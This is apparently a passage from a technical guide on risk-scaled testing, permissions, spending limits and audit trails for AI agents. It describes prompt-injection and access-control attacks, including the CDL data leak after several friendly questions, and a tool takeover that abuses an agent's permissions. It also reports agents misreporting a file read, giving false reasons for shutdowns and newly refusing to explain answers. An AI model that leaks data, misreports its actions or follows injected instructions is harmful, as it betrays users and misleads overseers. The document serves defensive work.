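The agency describes these outcomes in words but gives no pass rates, so we can learn from the trial which faults to look for, but not how common they are.

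In the joint exercise, the best model met every correctness and safety condition in 39% of runs in Singapore but only 8% in Korea, although the model and scenarios were the same. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the programs around the model. A score from someone else's test is therefore weak evidence about an agent with different tools and instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise argues that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use.

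Realistic testing can also be dangerous, and IMDA warns against giving an agent tools with real-world effects too early. A team can avoid most of the danger by testing on a staging system, which is a working copy of the live one, and treating a small staged release as the last test.

### How hostile the tests are

The mildest hostile tests simulate ordinary problems. Rabanser and colleagues made each agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and most models still performed well. Many had more trouble with reworded instructions. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and the agent should do the same thing either way. Rewording a request takes almost no effort, so even a team tool should get this test.

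Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. In a study cited by Syed and colleagues, Zhan and others tried 1,054 prompt injections on 30 agents. About one attack in four succeeded against an agent using GPT-4. That model is now old, but newer agents have failed such tests too. In the Singapore trial, testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and the agent sometimes opened whatever web address it received.

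The consultancy Knovel Engineering ran the most instructive hostile test, for City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company. CDL's managers use an agent to ask about the company's business, and each manager is allowed to see only some of the data. Knovel checked what each of seven user accounts could learn about each of four domains of data (property, finance, commercial and hospitality). For example, a tester logged in as someone with access only to property data and tried to find out a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised account received.

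The agent generally refused direct requests. It also refused an indirect question at the start of a conversation, but answered the same question after the tester had asked several legitimate ones. Neither the friendly conversation nor the indirect wording was enough alone. Knovel also found that the agent would correct a partly wrong statement about restricted data, revealing the correct version.

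Seven accounts and four domains make a grid of 28 cells. If Knovel had asked one direct question in each cell, the agent would probably have passed. Testing every cell with two kinds of wording and two kinds of conversation takes 112 tests, and only a quarter of them combine the conditions that caused the leak. Testers should therefore vary several conditions together as well as one at a time.

CDL fixed the leak, and Knovel tested again. The access controls now worked, but the agent had started refusing to explain how it reached its answers, though it had explained them properly before. A team that retests only the fault it fixed will miss side effects like this. The whole exercise, including the second round, took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50. That much effort is reasonable for an organisation-wide service but far too much for one person's notes assistant.

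Six cyber security agencies from five countries give broader advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend basing test scenarios on a model of likely threats, testing the agent at different levels of autonomy, and red teaming, in which people play the attacker. For sensitive systems, they also recommend testing whether the agent can get around its own safeguards.

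Hostile tests do not measure how often an agent will fail in normal use. Pan and colleagues compare them to accelerated testing in engineering, where harsh conditions make rare failures appear sooner. If 20% of injections succeed and one email in 10,000 contains an injection, the agent fails on one email in 50,000. But attackers will send more injections once they learn that injections work, so a team should not treat one in 50,000 as a stable rate.

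### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, and the result of one task tells us nothing about the next. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run is good evidence that the failure rate is below *p*. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. The number of tasks needed is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

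For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Twenty clean demonstrations therefore do not even rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10.

Requiring zero failures in 299 tasks can reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a tenth of the target failure rate of 1 in 100, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tasks. A team can instead run 473 tasks and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence that an agent meets the target. The good agent then passes 92% of the time. The team has to choose between the two rules before it sees the results.

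The team also has to count every attempt at the test. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-task test by luck. If the team runs the test ten times, making only trivial changes between attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 40%.

The team should also define in advance what counts as a serious failure, because a payment to the wrong person should count for more than a note in the wrong format. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare, severe failures. In their customer service tests, the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The thresholds in the table best suit serious failures, and a team can set a looser target for tasks the agent merely leaves unfinished.

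Marking errors can make the failure count wrong. The Singapore and Korean institutes used a model to mark the runs, and people who checked a tenth of them disagreed with the model on 6% to 7% of the verdicts on correctness and 18% of those on safety. One common error was to treat opening sensitive data as leaking it. With that much disagreement, automatic marking alone cannot show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Simple rules can check facts, such as whether a payment went out. People should review every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

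### Long tasks and repeated tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task if it never repairs a mistake and errors at different steps are unrelated. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could fail only about one step in 10,000.

A team could try to demonstrate that by testing about 30,000 single steps or by running 299 whole tasks, which contain 29,900 steps. The amount of work is nearly the same, but testing whole tasks doesn't require the team to assume that errors are unrelated, and it gives the agent a chance to repair them. This is a good reason to follow IMDA's advice and test entire workflows.

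Repeating the same task measures how consistently an agent succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *s* on each attempt, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *s*ᵏ, which is 0.59 for *s* = 0.9 and *k* = 5. Pan and colleagues call this all-of-*k* success and would also require that the agent leave no unwanted side effects. Many benchmarks instead report the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is 0.99999 here. That figure is relevant if someone can pick the best of five drafts, but not if the agent sends five payments, which must all be correct.

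All-of-*k* success also distinguishes agents with the same average. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, while another succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Both average 90%, but the first scores 0.90 on all-of-five success and the second scores 0.59. The first is easier to manage because its team can find the tasks it fails and stop assigning them to it.

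Buying a more capable model may not solve this. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in general assistant work. Some models released since the study may be more consistent, but a high benchmark score is not a reason to skip repeated tests.

### Related test cases

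The 3/*p* rule assumes independent tests. If a team runs each of 30 scenarios ten times, the 300 runs may not be independent. If the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the nine extra runs of it add no information. If every run passes, the team can then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10, instead of 1 in 100.

Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians use an approximate correction for related results:

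effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs. By the same formula, the 110 runs per model at each institute in the joint exercise would be equivalent to 20.

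Different scenarios can also overlap in what they test. A hundred refund requests that differ only in the customer's name test nearly the same thing. If one person or one model writes all the cases, they may all leave out the same situation. Drawing tasks from real records and getting cases from several people both help. The result still applies only to the kind of work the team sampled, so a test with no failures on English requests gives no evidence about how the agent handles Malay ones.

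The same problem affects safeguards. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 10% of cases, and a second agent checks its work but misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the checker has the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying failure rates without evidence of independence. The team should test the two agents together.

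### Graded standards and independent testers

Engineers in other fields have scaled testing to risk for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, assigns software a level based on the worst effect of a failure. A failure at Level A may cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, while one at Level D may cause only inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan. Each level has a set of objectives the developer must meet, such as establishing that the requirements are accurate and consistent. There are 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* confirms that a developer should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level, so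 a good result on one does not excuse a failure on another.

The number of objectives rises most from Level D to Level C. From Level B to Level A, the standard adds only two objectives but requires independent checking for many more of them. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 33 objectives at Level A that someone other than the person who did the work must verify, compared with 21 at Level B, 8 at Level C and 5 at Level D. Other published counts are three lower at every level, so the differences between levels are the same. For the riskiest agents, a team may similarly gain more from having an independent person do the testing than from adding another kind of test.

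The objectives are evidence that the developers worked carefully, but they do not measure how often the software fails. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) discusses evidence that the approach works and possible explanations for its success. Rushby warns that certification becomes harder as systems interact more, and agents interact more than a self-contained program does.

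IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets allowed failure rates for four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so Level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For a system that works continuously, Level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Few teams could show by testing that software meets such rates, and for software the standard relies mainly on prescribed methods of development and checking.

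NASA's software requirements, NPR 7150.2, define six classes of software by use, from spacecraft that carry people (Class A) to general business computing (Class F). A table shows which requirements apply to each class. NASA determines separately whether software is safety-critical, and safety-critical software must meet extra requirements.

The lightest of these models is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 guidance on computer software assurance. It covers software that medical device makers use in production and quality control. A maker considers what each function is for and whether its failure could endanger patients. High-risk functions need more rigorous tests, usually with written steps and expected results. For other functions, testers may explore the software without a script. Makers can also rely partly on their supplier's testing.

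Some of this carries over to agents, but all four assume software that behaves more predictably:

| Standard | What carries over | What assumes fixed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C | Every requirement for a level applies, and independence increases with risk | Tracing each requirement to lines of code |
| IEC 61508 | The target depends on how often the system must act | Using past failure rates to predict future ones |
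| NASA's classes | Class depends on use, with a separate check for safety-critical functions | Inspecting code to find out what the software will do |
| FDA guidance | Low-risk functions get light testing, function by function | Treating one successful scripted test as evidence that the function works |

In the program around a large language model, specific lines of code check permissions and limit payments, so a team can test those parts to the older standards. The team can use repeated trials to test the model's choices, such as whether to approve a refund, because nobody can trace those to a line of code.

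### What testing cannot show

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. The aviation target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and the software could not change in the meantime.

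Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote would reduce the testing needed only if their failures were known to be unrelated. If they were, and each version failed once in 100,000 hours, the chance of two failing together would be tiny. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of a program failed together more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli later pointed out that showing the failures to be independent would take as much testing as the original problem.

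Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's failure rate and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* tasks without a failure, the chance that the next *n* all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half. So 299 tasks without a failure give only about even odds of another 299. Someone who wants strong confidence in a million tasks must either test far more than a million or have good reasons for confidence before testing starts.

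Confidence in a program can also come from careful development methods, the developers' good record with similar systems, or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this, but they found no way to justify claims as extreme as one failure in a billion hours, and advised caution about building systems that need such claims. Their argument is stronger for agents, because a provider can replace the model and nobody can write a complete specification of good judgement.

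This limit applies only to extreme claims. Testing can establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which may be enough for many agents. Whether it is enough at Class 4 depends on how much work the agent does. If an agent handles 100,000 benefit applications a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means serious errors for 100 people. If the agency can tolerate only ten, it needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a serious error to establish. If it cannot run and mark that many, it should have a person check the decisions that could do the most harm, such as refusals.

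A Class 5 system needs protection beyond the agent's own good behaviour. For an agent that switches lines on a power grid, engineers can add an interlock, a simple device that blocks any command that would overload a line. If the agent sends a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 operations, and the interlock fails to block at most one dangerous command in 10,000, then a dangerous command gets through at most once in ten million operations. This works only if the agent and the interlock do not fail for the same reason, so the interlock should be conventional software or hardware and should not share data or a model with the agent. Engineers can then certify the interlock under the older standards.

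The six cyber security agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that controls a grid.

### Requirements for each class

Each class in the table below needs all the tests of the classes before it, plus its own. The numbers show how many different tasks an agent must attempt without a serious failure, not counting repeats of the same task.

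| Class | What to test | Setting | Repeats and sample | Hostility | Testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The owner's usual tasks, and whether forbidden tools stay blocked | Copies of the owner's files | 5 runs of each task | A planted instruction, if the agent reads email or the web | The owner, with the supplier's test results |
| 2 | Procedures, tool calls and errors | A sandbox with copies of the team's documents | 10 runs of each task, 29 different tasks | Reworded requests and broken tools | A colleague who did not build the agent |
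| 3 | Users' access rights, and agents working together | A staging copy of all connected systems | 299 different tasks | A red team that combines several attacks | A separate internal team |
| 4 | Legal duties, and results for different groups of people | Staging, then a small live release | 2,995 different tasks, or more if the volume of work requires it | Attacks designed for that service | An outside organisation |
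| 5 | Interlocks, and whether people can take over | A simulator, then live data without control | As for Class 4, but never as the only evidence | Attacks that assume the agent is already compromised | A body that can refuse release |

The sources support the ways testing increases with risk, but how much it increases from one class to the next is a judgement. IMDA recommends broader, more realistic and repeated tests, and the cyber security agencies recommend red teaming and regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. DO-178C is the model for making testers more independent as risk rises. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. None of these sources assigns the tests to five classes. The sample sizes are calculated from failure rates of 1 in 10 for Class 2, 1 in 100 for Class 3 and 1 in 1,000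 for Class 4. These rates are choices that a team should adjust to the harm at stake. From Class 3 upwards, the team should also rehearse using the kill switch and restoring data.

If a task costs two dollars to run and a person takes five minutes to mark it, the Class 3 sample costs about $600 to run and takes about 25 hours to mark. The Class 4 sample costs about $6,000 and takes about 250 hours, close to the time Knovel spent on CDL's agent. Simulators and outside testers add to this. This is little for a public service but far too much for a hobbyist, who will often run no formal tests at all, so the supplier has to do most of the testing for Class 1.

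The evidence applies only to the version the team tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it may affect. Repeating all 2,995 tasks after every reworded instruction would be wasteful, so a team can run a smaller set after small changes, covering past failures and the most harmful actions, and run the full sample after larger changes such as a new model or wider permissions.

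## Nonfunctional requirements by class

A test can show that an agent is good enough only if someone has decided what "good enough" means. Teams can take their list of qualities from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), which divides software quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has narrower parts. For example, reliability includes availability, and performance efficiency includes response time.

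A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts this model to AI. The draft of its second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), covers several qualities that conventional software standards leave out. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in time, and intervenability is the degree to which an operator can do so to prevent harm. Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps giving correct results under any circumstances. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned.

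For agents, the most important qualities are security, reliability, availability, latency (the delay before a result), cost, controllability and transparency. Neither standard lists cost separately. The closest match is resource utilisation, which means using no more than a specified amount of resources.

### From a wish to a requirement

"The agent should be fast" is not a testable requirement because it doesn't define "fast". A testable requirement has a measure, a threshold and a condition, such as "95% of password resets finish within 60 seconds while 200 requests are in progress". Without the condition, the team could test the agent when few requests are in progress. An average would also be a poor measure. If 90 resets take ten seconds each and ten take eight minutes each, the average is 57 seconds, which is within the threshold even though one user in ten waited eight minutes.

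Other wishes need the same treatment:

| Wish | Measure | Threshold | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure | Successful attempts to read a record the user may not see | 0 of 299 | Testers use every type of account and hold long conversations |
| Reliable | Tasks with a serious error | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Tasks come from last month's real requests |
| Affordable | Model and tool charges per completed task | At most $2 | The total includes retries and failed tasks |
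| Controllable | Time from an operator's pause command to the agent's last action | At most 10 seconds | The agent is working on 20 tasks |
| Transparent | Cases in which an operator correctly identifies why the agent acted | 9 out of 10 | The operator has five minutes and the normal screens |

### How the thresholds change with class

The thresholds below are judgements, since neither standard sets any. The error rates match the sample sizes for testing.

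| Quality | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Asks before changing anything outside the owner's accounts | Can reach only the group's data | Separate software checks every action | As Class 3, with temporary credentials for each change | Can command equipment only through an interlock |
| Reliability (serious errors) | No set rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 before the interlock |
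| Availability | No set level | 99% of working hours | 99.9% | 99.9% to 99.99% | At least 99.99% for the function, with or without the agent |
| Latency | Whatever the owner accepts | 95% of tasks within an agreed time | The same at peak load | As Class 3, plus a maximum wait for a person | A deadline for every action |
| Cost | Monthly cap | Caps per month and task | Caps per day and task | As Class 3, plus caps on payments to each customer | Caps that never interrupt the function |
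| Controllability | The owner can pause it | Any member can pause it | An operator can pause it within a minute | An operator can pause it within 10 seconds | Operators can take over by hand at any time |
| Transparency | The owner sees planned changes | Members know its limits and who answers for it | Staff can see when and why it acted | Affected people know they are dealing with an agent and how to object | Independent experts can examine the whole design |

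The latency requirement depends more on the task than on the class. A citizen may accept a day's wait for a benefits decision, while a programmer dislikes waiting a minute for a suggestion. The main change comes at Class 5, where an agent that controls equipment may have to meet a fixed deadline on every action, so a requirement that covers only 95% of actions is too weak.

Transparency requirements differ between classes mainly in who needs the information. At Class 4, that includes people who never chose to use the agent, and the law may require the provider to inform them. The EU postponed one of its transparency duties in 2026, but according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the delay does not cover providers of AI systems that interact directly with people.

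### Availability and correctness

Availability is the share of time that a service is working and users can reach it. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99% availability allows 88 hours of outage, 99.9% allows 8.76 hours and 99.99% allows 53 minutes. A service can meet 99.9% with twelve outages of 44 minutes or a single outage of 8.76 hours, so a team that cannot tolerate losing a working day should also set a maximum outage length and a recovery target.

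An agent is usually less available than the services it depends on. Suppose it needs a model provider, a database and a permission service, each available 99.9% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, all three work at once about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), or all but about 26 hours a year, so the team cannot promise 99.99%. A second model provider would help, but only if the two providers rarely fail together and the team has tested the agent with both models.

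At Class 5, keeping the function available to the country matters more than keeping the agent running. If operators can run the grid by hand, the agent can be out of service for hours without anyone losing power. It is probably cheaper and safer to maintain that ability than to build an agent that almost never stops.

An agent can also be available but wrong. The CEN draft warns that AI systems usually do not give correct results in all circumstances. Suppose a refund agent receives 100,000 requests a year, is available 99.9% of the time and handles 3% of the requests it accepts incorrectly. Outages affect about 100 requests, while errors affect about 3,000. A team that monitors only availability would miss the larger problem, and customers may not notice it either. The team therefore also needs to measure the share of accepted requests that the agent handles correctly, which people can estimate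 by checking a random sample every week.

### Identity and least privilege

If an employee's agent logs in with the employee's password, it can do everything the employee can. The records don't show which of them acted, and the company cannot lock out the agent without locking out the employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a register of agents, and refusing access to any agent not on it. Even a hobbyist can create a separate account for an assistant and share only the folders it needs.

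*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is permitted. An agent with a valid credential can still request something its user has no right to do. The agencies give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

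Least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires, limits the damage an agent can do. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If the agent could write only to the software it updates, the second request would fail. The system can also require that both the agent and the person asking have permission for an action. For the riskiest actions, it can issue a credential that expires as soon as the action is complete.

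Least privilege takes work because someone has to find out which permissions the agent needs, and tasks fail when one is missing, so teams are tempted to grant broad access. They can instead start with read-only access, review the requests that fail, and add permissions one at a time.

*Appendix A* of AWS's guide to agents recommends 150 practices, including separate permissions for agents and people. It rates 90 of them as high risk, so a small team cannot tell from the ratings alone where to start, and a risk class would help the team choose.

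### Isolation, rate limits and spending limits

Isolation keeps an agent in a sandbox during live use as well as testing, with its own files and restricted network access, so that a fault cannot easily spread. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) explains that isolation does not prevent an agent from making a harmful payment through a payment service it is allowed to use. A permission check can block that payment, but once it has allowed a script to start, it may not detect what the script does. An agent that both runs code and handles money therefore needs isolation and permission checks.

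Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act, and spending limits restrict how much money it can use. A sample policy in Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, a specification for permission checks, limits an agent to $5,000 per payment, $25,000 per day and 60 calls per minute. The daily cap allows only five payments of the maximum size per day, whereas the other two limits alone would let the agent pay out $300,000 a minute.

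Agents also need a limit on their running costs. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 60 calls a minute at five cents each, it will spend $1,440 in an eight-hour night. A daily cap of $20 would stop it in under seven minutes. But a cap that cuts off an agent halfway through updating a set of records could leave them inconsistent. It is usually better for the agent to stop accepting new tasks shortly before it reaches the cap, so that it has enough budget left to finish the current one.

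### Why limits belong outside the model

When a limit is written in an agent's instructions, the model weighs it against all its other input, including text from attackers. Ordinary code between the model and its tools can enforce the limit instead. If an attacker gets the model to request a $50,000 payment, code with a $5,000 limit blocks the payment.

Uchibeke tested this with a $5,000 bounty for attackers. Under a permissive policy, attempts to manipulate the model succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive one, none of 879 attempts by a comparable group succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this rules out a success rate above about 1 in 290, but attackers often repeat or adapt one another's ideas. A policy that blocks everything would also stop every attack, so a buyer should ask how much legitimate work the restrictive policy blocked.

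*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that keeps every credential that can change a system out of the model's reach. The design was tested on 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud infrastructure, and 2,500 of them were unsafe. Fixed rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests. The other 175 broke no rule, but the agent's stated reason contradicted the facts. For example, the agent asked to shut down a cluster for overheating when its temperature was normal. A second check compared the stated reasons with live measurements and blocked all 175. Real attackers could get past this check by inventing reasons that match the measurements.

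External limits also have gaps. Checks on single actions can miss leaks caused by a combination of actions, like the one between two connected agents. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a single agent that is allowed to both read private files and use the network. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems. A spending limit also can't ensure that a $200 refund goes to a customer who deserves it. Instructions are still useful for judgements like this, which can't be written as a simple rule. External limits also fail if the agent has another route to the same tool.

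### Microsoft's execution rings

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, combines several of these mechanisms. It borrows the idea of privilege rings from operating systems, which use them to keep ordinary programs away from the core of the system. A lower number means more privilege:

| Ring | Actions | Trust score needed | Default access | Default requests per second (burst) |
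| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, Root | Administration | No score is enough; a human engineer must approve | Full | 100 (200) |
| 1, Privileged | Irreversible changes | Above 0.95, plus consensus | Full | 50 (100) |
| 2, Standard | Changes that are at least partly reversible | Above 0.60 | Listed network destinations and granted folders | 20 (40) |
| 3, Sandbox | Reading only | None | No network or file access | 5 (10) |

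The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the agent's reputation with factors in its environment. Before each action, the software checks which ring the action requires and blocks the action if the agent's privilege is too low. An agent with a score of 0.80 is in Ring 2, so it can edit a document but cannot make an irreversible payment. It can request a temporary promotion, but promotion to Ring 1 requires a score of at least 0.85 and a sponsor's approval. A promotion lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most.

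The rate limiter is a token bucket. In Ring 3, the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 5 per second, and each request uses 1. If the agent sends 11 requests at once, 10 succeed and the last one fails. One second later, the agent can send 5 more.

These limits rise with privilege. A Ring 1 agent with a full bucket can make 100 + 50 × 60 = 3,100 requests in a minute, and each could be an irreversible change. The limits can protect servers from overload but do little to prevent harm to people. A company that adopts the rings should add a much lower limit for irreversible actions.

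The rings also treat all reading alike, so reading a weather forecast and reading a medical record both need only Ring 3. A good reputation from harmless tasks is also weak evidence that an agent can handle dangerous ones. The risk class could correct for this by setting the highest ring an agent may reach, whatever its score. For example, a Class 2 agent might never rise above Ring 2.

### When checks slow the agent down

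Checking every action improves security but adds delay. The total is roughly the delay per check multiplied by the number of steps. The table compares a Class 1 notes assistant that takes 20 steps per task with a Class 4 benefits agent that takes 200. The step counts and the two minutes for a person's approval are assumptions.

| Type of check | Delay per check | Class 1, 20 steps | Class 4, 200 steps |
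| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentWall, on the user's computer | 0.198 ms | 4 ms | 40 ms |
| He and Yu's control layer | 12.4 ms | 0.25 s | 2.5 s |
| Uchibeke's passport | 53 ms | 1.1 s | 10.6 s |
| A person's approval | 2 min | 40 min | 6 h 40 min |

The first figure is an average over only nine requests in *AgentWall* (2026), and the software refused one of them when it should have asked the user. The next two are medians, so a few slow checks could push the total higher. In He and Yu's test, 5% of checks took longer than about 21.7 ms.

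Automatic checks are fast enough to run on every step for both agents. If the model needs three seconds to choose each step, the benefits agent takes ten minutes, and even the slowest automatic check adds less than 2%. Having a person approve every step would take most of a working day. A Class 5 agent that must act within 100 ms, however, needs a faster local rule, because a 53 ms check would take about half of that time.

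A team can reduce the delay by using the fastest check for harmless reads and a thorough one for changes. If 180 of the 200 steps only read data, using a 0.198 ms check for those steps and a 53 ms check for the rest cuts the total delay from 10.6 seconds to about 1.1 seconds. The fast check should still record when the agent reads something sensitive, so that a later check can stop the agent from sending it elsewhere.

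Reusing an earlier approval is faster still but more dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker can then use account functions that should have required a new check.

### Safe defaults and reduced service

A safe default determines what happens when a check fails or the agent meets an unfamiliar case. In Uchibeke's design, the program blocks the action if the permission service is unavailable. A permission service with 99.9% availability could stop the agent for up to 8.76 hours a year. For payments, this downtime is usually better than letting the agent act unchecked.

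Defaults need detailed review. Microsoft's specification requires refusal when a check fails, and it gives unknown agents Ring 3 restrictions. But if an agent's ring is missing from the rate limit table, the agent gets the Ring 2 limit, which is four times higher than the Ring 3 limit.

Stopping an agent is not always safe. If an agent running a power grid freezes halfway through a switching sequence, part of the country may lose power. Engineers have to decide in advance which state is safe at each step and how conventional software or a person will bring the grid to that state.

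Many agents can offer a reduced service when something breaks. If the permission service fails, an IT support agent can still answer questions about the status of a request while password resets wait. If the model fails, requests can go straight to engineers, but only if they have time for them. At Dayos, people normally deal with about 40% of requests, so without the agent they would face about two and a half times as many. A team should rehearse working without the agent before it relies on people as a backup.

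### The EU's legal duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires some of these qualities in high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measures it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

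Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so the provider has to decide what "appropriate" means for each use. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates evidence that an assessor can check with a yes or no from matters of judgement. The yes-or-no evidence includes documented error rates, reports of robustness and security tests, and a system that alerts people when performance drops. Whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use is a matter of judgement, so a provider could have all of this evidence and still have set the threshold too low.

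The July 2026 amendment, which also postponed these duties, lets some providers avoid proving cybersecurity twice. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust, because a secure benefits agent may refuse eligible people.

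## Audit trails

An audit trail is a protected record of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. If a benefits agent refuses someone who is eligible, the agency has to find out what the agent did before it can fix the fault. The trail has to be useful months later to people who were not involved and who may not trust the agent's operator. It has to contain what the agent received and produced, because rerunning the agent with the same request can lead to different actions.

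### What to record

The table shows a record for an invented payment, in which a shop's agent refunds a customer $450.

| Question | Record |
| --- | --- |
| When did it happen, and in which task? | March 9, 2026, 14:03:07 UTC; task 318, step 12 |
| Who authorised the agent? | The head of customer service, for refunds up to $500, until March 31 |
| Who asked for the refund? | Customer 20417, through the web form |
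| Which version ran? | Refund agent 4.2, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
| What did it see? | Copies of the customer's message, order 7731 and refund policy 6 |
| Which tool did it call, with what input? | The payment service's refund function; order 7731, $450 |
| What did the permission check decide? | Allowed, if a person approves |
| Who approved it? | M. Tan at 14:02:41, after viewing the order and amount for 48 seconds |
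| What changed? | The customer received $450; payment reference 88213 |

The trail must include copies of the documents because the shop may rewrite its refund policy the next day. The payment reference lets an auditor compare the trail with the payment service's own records.

The program that handles the model's tool calls should write the audit trail, since a model's account of its own actions can be false. In the tests by the Singapore and Korean institutes, one agent claimed to have read a file that it could not open. The program's record would show the failed attempt. The program should write one entry before each call and another after it. If it crashes during a payment, staff can see from the first entry that the payment may have gone out, and check before anyone tries again.

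The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) recommend logging prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes to identities and privileges. IMDA advises organisations to decide first what they need the logs for, such as debugging or stopping an agent in time, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. Logging selectively is cheaper, but a team may discover after an incident that it didn't record the data it needs. From Class 3 upwards, it is sensible to follow the agencies' list for every task that changes something and keep shorter records of harmless read-only tasks.

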